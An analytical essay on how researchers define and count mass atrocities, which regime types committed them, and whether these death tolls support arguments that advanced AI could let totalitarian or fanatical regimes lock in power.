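# Which regimes commit mass atrocities, and what this implies for AI lock-in

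## What counts as a mass atrocity, a regime type and lock-in

Mass atrocities are large-scale, systematic attacks on civilians. The term has no formal legal definition, but the Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, uses it to cover genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. Leader Maynard (2022) estimates in *Ideology and Mass Killing* that between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900. By comparison, about 34 million soldiers died in battle in the twentieth century.

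Since the early 1980s, social scientists have systematically compared mass atrocities to learn what sort of government commits them and when. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have used this history to argue, roughly, that the worst AI futures are those in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime gains lasting control. They reason that such regimes did most of the mass killing of the past, and that advanced AI could let a regime hold power for a very long time. Researchers define the terms in each step of this argument differently, and some of the findings change with the definition.

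### Genocide, politicide, democide and mass killing

Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948. The Convention defines genocide as certain acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". An act must have this intent and target one of these four kinds of group to qualify. It doesn't have to involve killing, since the listed acts also include preventing births within the group and transferring its children to another group.

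The Genocide Convention's list of protected groups omits political groups. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, blames the Soviet Union and its allies, but the drafting history is more mixed. Eastern European and some Latin American states objected that political groups were less stable than the other groups, and that protecting them would hamper action against subversive movements at home. The drafting committee first voted 29 to 3 to include political groups, then reversed itself at the request of the United States by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the American delegate said his country had agreed to the omission in the hope that the convention would be adopted unanimously.

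As a result, a government can kill very many people for their politics without legally committing genocide. Schabas, in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, an introductory note for the UN, argues that the category of crimes against humanity has since filled this gap more or less satisfactorily. It expanded during the 1990s to include acts committed in peacetime and a much broader range of victims.

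Harff filled this gap by coining "politicide" for the same kind of destruction aimed at a group that the killers define by its political opposition to them. Politicide can be hard to distinguish from genocide. Many people call Iraq's 1987 Anfal campaign against the Kurds a genocide, but Harff classes it as a politicide because the army targeted the mainly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while other Kurds still served in the Iraqi bureaucracy and army.

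"Democide" is a much wider term, which the political scientist R. J. Rummel used for all murder by governments, including genocide, politicide and massacre. Harff explains in a later essay on his work that it also includes deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines but excludes civilians who die in attacks on primarily military targets. The victims need not belong to any particular group. Rummel counted individual deaths, while most of his colleagues count episodes, so his figures are easy to add up into grand totals.

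"Mass killing" is the intentional killing of a large number of civilians or other noncombatants. The killers need not aim to destroy a group, and many datasets include killings by rebels as well as by states. The term covers most genocides, along with many cases that are not genocides. The project's *Why we assess risks of mass killing rather than genocide* gives a practical reason to prefer the wider term, which is that there are too few past genocides for a statistical model to learn from.

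### How many deaths, and whose

Counting cases requires a definite threshold for "a large number" of deaths. *Final Solutions* (Valentino 2013) uses at least 50,000 deaths within five years. The Early Warning Project counts a case when an armed group causes the deaths of at least 1,000 civilians in the same country within a year, as members of one targeted group. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues 2020) requires only 25 deaths in a year, but applies a stricter test of intent, which requires that the killers aim to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group, or to make its members believe that the group's survival is in immediate danger.

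Harff refuses on principle to define genocide by a body count. A few hundred deaths can qualify if the authorities pursue the group's destruction over a substantial period. She therefore leaves out isolated massacres, such as those in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in 1982. Leader Maynard, who uses a working threshold of 10,000 deaths a year, calls the placing of the line "rather arbitrary" and says a threshold should really scale with population size.

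Whether the persecution of Iran's Baha'is, a religious minority, counts as a mass atrocity depends heavily on the definition. Harff's 2003 figure is about 900 deaths under Ayatollah Khomeini's government, and she counts the episode as a genocide. Khomeini ruled for about ten years, so the average was some 90 deaths a year, above the floor of 25. Butcher and colleagues suggest counting an episode with fewer than 1,000 total deaths as genocide only if there is strong evidence of intent, including both public statements and visible preparation. On its own, the episode fails the Early Warning Project's test, and it has less than a fiftieth of the deaths that Valentino's requires. In her later essay, however, Harff puts the dead at "a few thousands". If enough of them died in a single year, the episode would meet the threshold of 1,000. The estimate matters as much as the definition here, and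 such estimates are often poor.

A dataset can also leave out conflicts with large death tolls. Harff's 2003 list includes a politicide in Angola from 1975 to 2001, by both the government and the rebel movement UNITA, with 500,000 victims. Butcher and colleagues leave it out. They judge that most of the civilians died of disease and starvation brought on by the war, and that retreating troops on either side were as likely to attack their own supporters as the enemy's. For 1955 to 2017, the dataset built on Harff's definition contains 44 genocides and politicides, and Butcher and colleagues' dataset contains 72.

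Definitions also differ on whether they include atrocities committed abroad. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) limits its project to violence within countries and tells its forecasters to ignore atrocities by foreign militaries. Leader Maynard includes violence abroad, and one of his four main cases is the Allied area bombing of Germany and Japan. This difference affects comparisons between democracies and dictatorships, because a dataset of killings at home leaves out any that a democracy commits abroad.

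### From liberal democracy to totalitarian rule

Regime type means the rules by which people gain power and the limits on what they can do with it. At one end is liberal democracy, where voters can remove the government in competitive elections, and courts, legislatures and individual rights constrain it between elections. At the other end is dictatorship. The usual way of classifying dictatorships comes from the political scientist Juan Linz, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that they come in two kinds, authoritarian and totalitarian. Authoritarian rulers monopolise government but leave the church, the army and business some independence, and ordinary people are mostly safe if they stay out of politics. Linz's model was Franco's Spain. Totalitarian rulers enforce an official ideology, make people take part in politics through a single party and its organisations, and leave them almost no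 private life. The standard examples are Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union.

For decades, researchers doing statistical work mostly used the Polity index to measure regime type. Polity's coders rate each country in each year on how its chief executive comes to office, what constrains that executive, and how openly people can organise and compete for influence. From these ratings they build a democracy score and an autocracy score, each from 0 to 10, and subtract the autocracy score from the democracy score to get a result between −10 and +10. By convention, a country at +6 or above is a democracy, one at −6 or below is an autocracy, and one in between is mixed.

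The score doesn't measure ideology or private life, so no point on the scale separates authoritarian from totalitarian rule. Saudi Arabia spent decades at −10, the lowest score, yet Harff points out that its state executions number only in the hundreds.

Ideology, meaning what rulers hold power for, is separate from how they hold it. Leader Maynard defines ideology broadly, as a distinctive political worldview that guides thought and action, so every government has one. Chile after 1973 and Ethiopia after 1974 were both ruled by military juntas that had seized power, but the Chilean officers were fierce anti-communists and the Ethiopian ones became Marxists. Harff lists both juntas for politicides of similar size, with 5,000 to 10,000 victims in Chile and about 10,000 in Ethiopia.

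Linz's scheme does not separate unlimited power from ideology, since an enforced ideology is part of what makes a regime totalitarian. If totalitarian regimes did kill far more people than other dictatorships, the cause might be the unlimited power, the ideology, or only the combination, and we could not tell which from the label alone.

The definition of mass killing can reverse a finding about regime type. Butcher and colleagues used a newer scale with four steps: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy (which holds elections, though not fair ones), electoral democracy and liberal democracy. They ran the same statistical model on several definitions of killing, allowing for war, coups, income and population. For mass killing by states, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the odds of one starting in an electoral democracy were about a fifth of those in a closed autocracy. For targeted mass killing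 by anyone, with a threshold of 25 deaths, the odds were about twice as high in an electoral democracy as in a closed autocracy.

Most of the reversal comes from attacks by rebels and other non-state groups, which are much more common in electoral democracies. Butcher and colleagues conclude that regime type has no significant association with targeted killing by governments. That seems too strong, because their estimate for electoral democracies is negative and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They present all of these results as associations, not causal effects.

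### Lock-in and power concentration

Lock-in occurs when particular values or rulers become very hard to displace for a very long time. Power concentration occurs when one person or a small group gains decisive political, military or economic power. Discussions of AI often conflate the two, understandably, because a small group with overwhelming power is well placed to entrench itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats them as two overlapping problems.

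One of their examples has lock-in without concentration of power. Two nations sign a treaty and verifiably build its terms into their automated militaries, so that neither army can break it. The agreement could persist indefinitely, even if both governments came to regret it, while power stayed divided between them. Concentration without lock-in is easy to find in history. The Khmer Rouge controlled Cambodia about as completely as any rulers have controlled any country, but a Vietnamese invasion removed them from power in January 1979, less than four years after they took it.

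Whether a regime is "very hard to displace" is a matter of degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a stable global totalitarian regime among the gravest dangers even if a successful revolution were possible but very unlikely. This seems the sensible way to use the term "lock-in", since almost nothing would qualify if it had to be strictly permanent.

Neither condition has to lead to mass killing. The treaty between the two nations might well prevent a war. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has concentrated power for generations, and its death toll is small compared with those on Harff's list. Mass killing can also happen without either condition. In 1989 and 1990 the elected government of Sri Lanka authorised military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of the JVP, a Marxist movement then in revolt, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died.

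### Which regimes start, which kill most, which last

A claim that some kind of regime is "the worst" can answer any of three questions. The first is about onset, meaning whether a mass killing begins at all. Most statistical studies address this question, and they count every episode equally. Harff's list of 37 episodes, for example, includes both Burma in 1978, with 5,000 victims, and Cambodia, with between 1.9 and 3.5 million.

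Severity is the number of people killed once a mass killing has begun. A condition that makes onset more likely does not necessarily make the killing deadlier. Findings about severity can also depend on a few very large cases, whose causes are hard to separate. Rummel's death totals bear mainly on severity.

The third question is which regimes last, and it requires different evidence, the record of how governments survive and fall. Anyone who argues from past death tolls to the danger of lock-in needs some reason to think that deadlier regimes last longer. The Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia was extremely deadly but held power for less than four years. The Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, but the worst of its killing was over by the time Stalin died in 1953, and it survived another 38 years without killing on that scale at home.

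## The argument from past death tolls to AI lock-in

Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, make the fullest version of the case from history to AI. They published it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many people who work on AI risk post and argue. They do not number their premises, but the case comes down to five claims:

1. Totalitarian and fanatical regimes did most of the mass killing since 1800.
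2. They did it because of what their rulers and followers valued.
3. Regimes like these would use advanced AI to stay in power, perhaps for good.
4. Even once they were secure, they would go on doing great harm.
5. So keeping advanced AI under liberal democratic control is one of the main safeguards.

They use "fanaticism" to mean the combination of absolute certainty, a division of people into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means. They think this mindset usually comes before the political system. They point out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held such views years before taking power, and then built totalitarian states to act on them.

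Althaus and colleagues base their claims about AI on the observation that subjects have rarely overthrown the most totalitarian rulers. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI could make revolt even harder by improving surveillance and propaganda, and life extension or a working software copy of a ruler's brain might let one person rule indefinitely. Althaus and colleagues also think that fanatics often want their enemies to suffer for its own sake, so being secure in power would not satisfy them. They conclude that an AI that faithfully does what its controller wants could produce the worst outcomes if the controller is a fanatic. They recommend restricting fanatical regimes' access to AI chips, guarding AI models against theft, preventing coups that AI makes easier, and training AI systems to have humane characters of their own.

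The historical claim cannot support this argument alone. If past regimes killed mainly because wars or rivals threatened them, a regime that AI had made perfectly safe might have little reason to kill, whereas safety would only help a regime that killed because it wanted certain people dead. The argument also doesn't depend entirely on history. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, a co-author writes that fanaticism would still be a concern if it had caused only a few past atrocities. But the death tolls are the part that anyone can check, and they give the argument most of its intuitive force.

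### What Althaus and colleagues counted

Their list has 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten largest account for 181 million, or 68 per cent. They average 18 million deaths each, compared with about 800,000 for the other 106. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up most of the total.

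The ten include Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China, and the Second World War, which takes up three entries. They also include two nineteenth-century conflicts in China: the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah led a holy war, and the Dungan Revolt. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers, and the Congo Free State under King Leopold II of Belgium, which they attribute mainly to greed.

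The breakdown by regime type covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths. These events total 253 million deaths, and the percentages here are shares of that total rather than of the 266 million. Totalitarian regimes account for 153 million deaths (60 per cent), authoritarian regimes for 76 million (30 per cent) and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Non-governmental groups account for most of the rest.

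They also divide the same deaths by motive. Fanatical actors account for 174 million (69 per cent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 per cent). The other 39 million or so are in neither group, presumably because the killers' motives were mixed or unclear. Even if all of these were counted as non-fanatical, the fanatical share would still be 69 per cent.

The two ways of dividing the deaths overlap heavily. Of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian regimes, 138 million, or 90 per cent, also count as fanatical. So the totals, like the label "totalitarian", cannot separate the effect of unlimited power from that of ideology. They can support the first of the five claims but are almost no use for assessing the second.

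The count is also broader than mass killing because it includes soldiers, without whom the First World War could hardly be one of the ten deadliest events. Leader Maynard's range of 80 to 200 million covers only mass killings since 1900. It isn't obvious which way excluding soldiers would move the result. Doing so would remove much of the First World War's death toll, and no totalitarian regime fought in that war, but it would also remove the millions of soldiers who died on the Eastern Front in the Second World War.

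Deaths are an imperfect measure of harm, as Althaus and colleagues acknowledge. They hold North Korea responsible for only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, yet most of its 26 million people live in poverty and fear. They chose to count deaths because misery is harder to measure. They also say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications.

### Rummel's earlier count

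Rummel had already made a similar claim about the twentieth century. In *Death by Government* (1994) he estimated that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers who died in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths (82 per cent) to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

Rummel argued that "power kills" and that absolute power kills absolutely. In his view, rulers who face no elections, courts or free press can kill whomever they like, and over time many of them will, so the checks on a government matter more than its beliefs. Althaus and colleagues largely agree with Rummel about who did the killing but disagree about why. For AI, Rummel's explanation implies that any small group with unchecked power is dangerous, even if its members hold liberal views, while the explanation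 from Althaus and colleagues implies that the danger depends greatly on which group holds power.

A LessWrong commenter on their post takes a position close to Rummel's. The commenter argues that the Mongols and the European colonisers killed on a huge scale because they were far stronger than their victims, and that the remedy is to spread power out. The authors' side replies that evenly matched rivals are more likely to fight destructive wars, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant, were unusually peaceful.

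That reply seems to fit wars between states better than the killing of people who cannot fight back, which is what Rummel was trying to explain. The Rwandan genocide also took place in those years, and American dominance did not prevent it because the United States had little interest in stopping it.

Rummel's totals have drawn heavy criticism. He gathered published estimates of very uneven quality and settled on a middle figure. Death estimates cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few wild guesses will pull the middle figure up. The historian Tomislav Dulić argued that flaws in Rummel's statistical method made his numbers too high, according to the Wikipedia mirror Knowledge (XXG), which also describes Rummel's response as unconvincing. For Yugoslavia, Rummel's yearly figures differ considerably from Harff's data and correlate only weakly with them.

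Rummel's largest single figure, nearly 62 million Soviet killings, is also one of the most doubtful. In 2011, two decades after the Soviet archives began to open, the historian Timothy Snyder estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Rummel's figure covers a longer period, from 1917 to 1987, but the extra years cannot explain a gap of more than 50 million.

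Overcounting Soviet deaths by 50 million is a serious error, but correcting it doesn't change his main result, the ranking of regimes. If we replace his Soviet figure with 9 million and change nothing else, the total falls to about 116 million and the totalitarian share falls from 82 to 73 per cent.

Other compilers reach different totals. A table at The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, gives 203.5 million deaths for its list of the worst regimes. Such totals depend on judgements about who was responsible. For example, the table attributes 1.1 million murders between 1900 and 1917 to Tsarist Russia, but about half a million of the victims were Kurds in Turkey whom Armenian irregulars from the Russian Empire killed during the First World War. Another compiler might reasonably attribute those deaths to a non-governmental group.

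### A share of deaths is not a rate

A fair comparison of regimes has to account for how many people each kind governed and for how long. If 60 per cent of all people since 1800 had lived under totalitarian rule, it would be unremarkable for totalitarian regimes to have caused 60 per cent of the deaths. The usual approach is to divide the deaths by person-years. A person-year is one person living for one year, so a country of 50 million people accumulates 500 million person-years in a decade.

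These estimates are rough, but the differences between regime types are large enough that this hardly matters. The world's population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to about 8 billion now, which gives some 615 billion person-years. Mao's China accounts for about 20 billion of these and Stalin's Soviet Union for 4 or 5 billion. Nazi Germany and the lands it occupied add less than 2 billion, and North Korea slightly less than that. These four regimes total about 27 billion. Adding the post-Stalin Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies would bring the total to about 41 billion. Democracies account for perhaps 180 billion, and most of the rest were lived under monarchies, empires, colonies and ordinary dictatorships, which the table treats as authoritarian.

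| Regime type | Deaths (millions), from Althaus and colleagues | Share of deaths | Person-years (billions) | Deaths per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | 153 | 60% | 27–41 | 370–570 |
| Authoritarian | 76 | 30% | about 400 | about 19 |
| Democratic | under 8 | under 3% | about 180 | under 5 |

On these figures, totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent of the deaths in only 4 to 7 per cent of the person-years. Counting deaths per person-year therefore makes their record look much worse than their share of deaths alone does, but it narrows the gap between authoritarian regimes and democracies. Authoritarian regimes caused at least ten times as many deaths as democracies, but they also governed more than twice as many person-years, so their rate is only about four or five times as high.

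Many of the victims lived in countries that the killers invaded, so the last column shows the deaths a regime caused per person it governed, not the risk to its own subjects. Most of the democratic person-years come after 1950, and the great powers have not fought a world war since then. This calmer period may explain some of the low democratic rate.

People may also decide what to call a regime partly by how many people it killed. If someone calls the Soviet Union totalitarian under Stalin and only authoritarian afterwards, they draw the line almost exactly where the mass killing stopped, and the high totalitarian rate is then partly a result of the labels. But under the wider definition in the table, which counts the later Soviet Union as totalitarian too, the totalitarian rate is still about twenty times the authoritarian one.

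The next test is to remove the largest cases, which is easy with Rummel's figures because he gives a total for every regime. His three largest totals, for the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany, add up to about 118 million deaths. Without them, 51 million deaths remain, and the totalitarian share falls from 82 to 39 per cent. Authoritarian governments become the largest group, with 56 per cent.

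The data from Althaus and colleagues would show much the same pattern. They estimate that the Second World War, Mao, Stalin and the Taiping Rebellion together caused over 100 million deaths. If the German, Soviet and Chinese regimes were responsible for 80 million of these, removing those deaths would cut the totalitarian share from 60 to 42 per cent.

The ranking by rate holds up better. The totalitarian regimes that remain in Rummel's data, such as Pol Pot's Cambodia, North Korea, Vietnam and the communist states of Eastern Europe, governed about a twentieth of the remaining person-years but still did 39 per cent of the remaining killing. These figures combine regimes that behaved very differently, however. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a quarter of all Cambodians, while most of Eastern Europe saw no mass killing after Stalin's death.

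Removing the largest atrocities shows how many independent pieces of evidence there are. For the raw share of deaths, there are about three. Althaus and colleagues could object that the worst atrocities should stay in when the worry is about the worst possible future. They are right that extreme cases matter most from a long-term perspective, but that doesn't add to the number of independent cases. The same list drawn up in 1913 would have had the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo near the top, and no twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. Three decades later the list looked completely different, and another event on the scale of the Second World War could change it again.

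### Famine and the test of intention

Althaus and colleagues exclude famines that they consider unintended. The largest of these are the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of 1959–61 that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They include the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, because they think the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

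They relax the rule for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo. For these, they count all deaths, including those from disease and starvation, because nineteenth-century records seldom separate causes of death. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts, but argue that armies in those wars deliberately created the conditions in which people starved. Their argument is reasonable, but counting all deaths makes the nineteenth-century events look larger relative to the twentieth-century ones than a single rule would.

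They count only intentional deaths because they want to predict the future, and they think intentional killing is the best evidence of people's terminal preferences, meaning what people want for its own sake. Most deaths in history came from disease, hunger and old age, and are little evidence of what anyone wanted. Technology has already reduced deaths from disease and hunger, and superintelligent AI might nearly eliminate them. Most of the remaining harm would then be intentional.

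Another reader had objected that this is circular, since anyone who looks only at intentional killing is bound to find fanatics. In the Forum discussion, a co-author replies that people also kill on purpose for strategic advantage, for resources or out of megalomania, and that two of the ten worst events were not fanatical. This answers the charge of circularity but weakens the reason for the rule. If people often kill on purpose as a means to something else, intentional killing isn't such good evidence of what they want for its own sake. Leopold's agents, for example, deliberately killed Congolese workers as a means of getting him rubber.

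Another commenter suggests that British Empire officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about the Indian famines. The reply is that free-market ideology probably contributed, but that including famines would not change the picture much, because the Great Leap Forward would also count, and that was plainly the work of fanatical zeal. A further objection in the reply is that counting famines raises the question of why pandemics, cancer and old age should not count too.

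The last part of this reply is weak, because a government that has grain and chooses not to distribute it is responsible for the resulting deaths in a way that nobody is responsible for deaths from old age. But the first part is correct for totalitarian regimes. Adding the famines under Mao and under the British raises the total from 253 million to about 310 million. The totalitarian figure rises from 153 to 183 million, and its share hardly changes, from 60 to 59 per cent. The two sets of famines had similar death tolls, so their effects on the share nearly cancel out.

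Rummel originally left the Great Leap famine out of his count because he thought Mao had not intended it. In 2005, after reading a new biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and added 38 million deaths to his total. The total rose mainly because he had revised his view of what Mao knew and intended, rather than his estimate of how many people died.

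The deeper disagreement is over whether harm through indifference will disappear as technology improves. One commenter asks why a wish to kill enemies should shape the distant future more than, for example, a wish to preserve nature as it is, when wild animals already suffer on an enormous scale. The authors reply that nature lovers do not want the suffering itself and might agree to end it if they lost nothing they cared about or were offered enough in return, whereas fanatics would refuse any such bargain.

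That seems right about the most extreme fanatics, but it assumes that indifferent rulers will let others be helped when they themselves lose little by it. British India is evidence against that. During the famine of 1876–78, the colonial government could have done far more, but it let grain exports continue because it believed in leaving the market alone. A ruler with advanced AI might be able to feed everyone and still not bother. Such a ruler would do great harm without the hatred that Althaus and colleagues are looking for.

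Counting famines would also add some evidence in favour of democracy. As another commenter notes, the economist Amartya Sen found that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A government that must face the voters has a strong reason to keep them fed. India suffered repeated famines under British rule, when the people who starved had no vote over their government, but it has fitted Sen's pattern since independence.

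### Colonies, dates and the Second World War

We could classify a colony's regime by the colony's own institutions or by the government at home. British India counts as authoritarian under the first method, and so does the Congo Free State, which Leopold ruled as a private possession although Belgium had an elected parliament. Under the second, India's classification depends on Britain, whose Parliament was ultimately responsible for India, though Britain became a full democracy only in the twentieth century.

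The choice barely affects the totalitarian share but greatly changes the democratic one. If the famines are included and India's deaths are assigned to Britain as a democracy, the democratic share rises from under 3 per cent to about 11 or 12 per cent. If India counts as authoritarian instead, the democratic share stays below 3 per cent and the authoritarian share becomes about 33 per cent. The low figure for democracies is therefore much less secure than the high figure for totalitarian regimes. Assigning deaths to the outside states that sponsored the killers could change the democratic figure further.

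Rummel raised his estimate of killings by colonial governments in the twentieth century from 870,000 to 50 million after reading about the Congo. This increase and the addition of China's Great Leap famine brought his total for the century to 262 million. That total is close to the 266 million of Althaus and colleagues only by coincidence, since their count starts a century earlier, includes soldiers and leaves out the famine.

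The starting date of 1800 also affects the result. It is not an unusual choice. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) starts in the same year and finds that all three factors are associated with atrocities between then and 2020. But totalitarian states barely existed before the twentieth century, so any earlier starting date must lower their share of deaths. Althaus and colleagues estimate that the Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Adding 30 million deaths would reduce the totalitarian share to 54 per cent, and going back to the Mongol conquests would reduce it further.

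None of this would make totalitarian regimes look safer, since they cannot have killed anyone before they existed. A longer view does show that conquerors and slave traders could kill tens of millions of people without a modern totalitarian state, but it is less clear that they did so without fanaticism. The LessWrong commenter offers the Mongols as killers who simply wanted an empire. The reply is that Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had granted him the right to rule the world, and the commenter answers that the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions. Both facts are compatible with Genghis Khan having been a fanatic about his own authority and little else, which shows how broadly the label can be applied.

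World population was also much smaller in the past, so the same number of deaths was a larger fraction of humanity. Althaus and colleagues consider adjusting for this. Scaled to today's population, the Taiping Rebellion's death toll would be about 150 million, and the Napoleonic Wars, which killed about 6 million people, would probably enter the top ten. Because Althaus and colleagues regard the Napoleonic Wars as mainly a contest between great powers, the number of fanatical events in the top ten would then fall from eight to seven.

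Splitting the Second World War into three affects that count more than anything else. If the war were a single entry, only eight of the present ten would remain, six of them fanatical, and two new events would join the list, so the count could be anything from six to eight out of ten. Althaus and colleagues reply that the war, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion would still make up a clear majority of the deaths. The "over 100 million" they give for these four is a majority of the 181 million in the top ten, but a majority of all 266 million would need more than 133 million. The split doesn't affect their shares by regime type, because 153 million deaths are 60 per cent of 253 million however many events we divide them into.

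## What predicts mass killing once a crisis has begun

We cannot tell from death totals whether unlimited power or ideology was to blame, because the regimes that killed the most people had both. Statistical studies of the onset of mass killing are somewhat more useful because they compare governments that killed with governments in similar trouble that did not. Some of those governments were dictatorships with no extreme ideology, and a few had the ideology but also held elections, so we have at least a chance of separating the effects of power and ideology.

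Most later researchers have built on Harff's 2003 study or disputed it. The CIA commissioned the study in 1998, after President Clinton called for early warning of genocide. Her data start in 1955, so they exclude the killings under Hitler and Stalin and include only two episodes under Mao, Tibet in 1959 and the Cultural Revolution. Her results mostly concern the smaller, more frequent mass killings of the later twentieth century, rather than the few enormous ones that account for most of the deaths.

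### Harff's comparison of 126 crises

Genocide has rarely begun in a country at peace. All but one of the 37 episodes on Harff's list started during or soon after a civil war, a revolution or the violent collapse of a regime. The exception is Syria's campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood in 1981–82, which took place during a rebellion too small for the database she used. But most such crises do not lead to genocide. Harff therefore set aside countries such as Canada, where the risk is negligible, and asked why Rwanda's crisis led to genocide when Liberia's did not.

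Her sample consists of 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide occurred in 35 of them. She recorded conditions in each country and used logistic regression to estimate how much each condition multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide when the others stayed the same. She tried many conditions and kept six.

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds ratio | p-value |
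|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Full or partial democracy | 3.40 | 0.03 |
| Earlier genocide since 1955 | None | 3.39 | 0.09 |
| Low trade (25th percentile) | High trade (75th percentile) | 2.58 | below 0.01 |
| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | Elite from most or all groups | 2.56 | 0.09 |
| Exclusionary ideology | None | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| High upheaval over 15 years (75th percentile) | Low upheaval (25th percentile) | 1.70 | 0.05 |

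The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if the factor made no difference. Three of the six meet the usual 5 per cent standard, and ideology narrowly misses it. (Harff prints the figure for autocracy as 3.50 in one table and 3.40 in another. Her coefficient gives 3.40.)

Some of the factors that had little or no effect are surprising. Neither ethnic diversity nor poverty, which Harff measured by infant mortality, affected whether a crisis turned into genocide, although poverty makes civil wars and coups more likely. Active discrimination against minorities had only a weak effect. Membership of international organisations had no significant effect, but trade had a strong one. Harff thinks that a government with many trading partners has more to lose from their disapproval and more resources for managing a crisis.

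The odds ratio of 3.40 for autocracy applies to the odds of genocide, so how much autocracy raises the probability depends on which other risk factors are present. In Harff's model, a country in crisis with none of the six risk factors has a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide. Autocracy alone raises this to 9 per cent, and an exclusionary ideology alone raises it to about 7 per cent. (Harff describes these as increases of 9 and 7 points, but by her coefficients they are the new totals.) With all six factors present, the chance is 90 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 66 to 98).

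People usually cite the study for its 74 per cent accuracy. Harff treated any crisis with a score of at least 25 per cent as a warning. On that rule, the model identified 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide and correctly gave no warning for 66 of the 91 that did not. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right in 72 per cent of cases while missing every genocide, and 25 of the model's 51 warnings were false alarms. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen crisis that led to genocide than to a randomly chosen one that did not. It does so 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

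Two of the nine genocides that Harff's model missed were in Chile after 1973 and the Philippines after 1972. Harff used data from the year before the killing, when both countries were still democracies. Pinochet then overthrew Chile's democracy, Marcos shut down democracy in the Philippines, and both killed as dictators. Harff argues that timing problems like these explain five of the nine misses, and that the model's real success rate with genocides is 89 per cent. That figure is generous, since she did not check whether the model got any of its 26 successes right by luck. But she is right about Chile and the Philippines, which were no longer democracies when the killing began and show that democratic restraint ends when somebody abolishes the democracy.

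### Hazlett's correction

Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned* (2011) reran the analysis and found a more serious problem with timing. For crises that led to genocide, Harff's data came from the year before the killing began. For the other crises, they came from some point between the year before the crisis and three years into it. Guatemala's revolutionary war, for example, began in 1966 and its politicide in 1978, so the model used data from 1977. An analyst in 1966 could not have known that 1977 was the year to use.

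This made the model look better than it was, because it was never tested on a year like 1967, when Guatemala was already at war but the politicide was more than a decade away. The hard part of forecasting is distinguishing such years from those just before a genocide.

It also left the meaning of the scores unclear. Harff describes them in one place as the chance of genocide during a crisis and in another as the chance that it will begin within a year. The scores predict about eight times too many genocides if they are read as yearly forecasts. There were more than 1,000 country-years of crisis in the period and only 35 onsets, so fewer than 3.5 per cent of these years came just before a genocide. In Harff's data the proportion is 35 out of 126, or 28 per cent. The ambiguity mattered because campaign groups had based their watch lists partly on Harff's six warning signs.

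To fix this, Hazlett took every country's data from the year before its crisis began and estimated the chance of genocide at any time during the crisis. He also merged two pairs of entries that each described one crisis, which left 124 entries. On the corrected data the model worked about as well as before, but two of the six factors were no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for an earlier genocide fell from 1.22 to 0.57, and the one for a minority elite fell from 0.94 to 0.49. The coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means no effect.

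Hazlett dropped both factors and re-estimated the rest. Autocracy now had an odds ratio of about 5.8 (coefficient 1.76) and exclusionary ideology one of about 3.7 (coefficient 1.32), both larger than in Harff's original model. The reduced model correctly identified 27 of the 33 genocides that remained after the merging, and 55 per cent of the cases it flagged were genocides.

A history of genocide may still make a difference. The coefficient of 0.57 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, but with so few genocides in the data, the p-value implies a 95 per cent range for that ratio from roughly 0.4 to 8. The data are therefore compatible with a large effect or none. Hazlett adds that the records begin in 1955. A country that has had no crisis since then counts as having no earlier genocide, although we do not know what its government would have done in a crisis.

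The same uncertainty makes it impossible to tell from these data whether autocracy or ideology matters more, though both seem to matter. On the same rough calculation, the range for autocracy is about 2 to 17, and the range for ideology is about 1.3 to 11.

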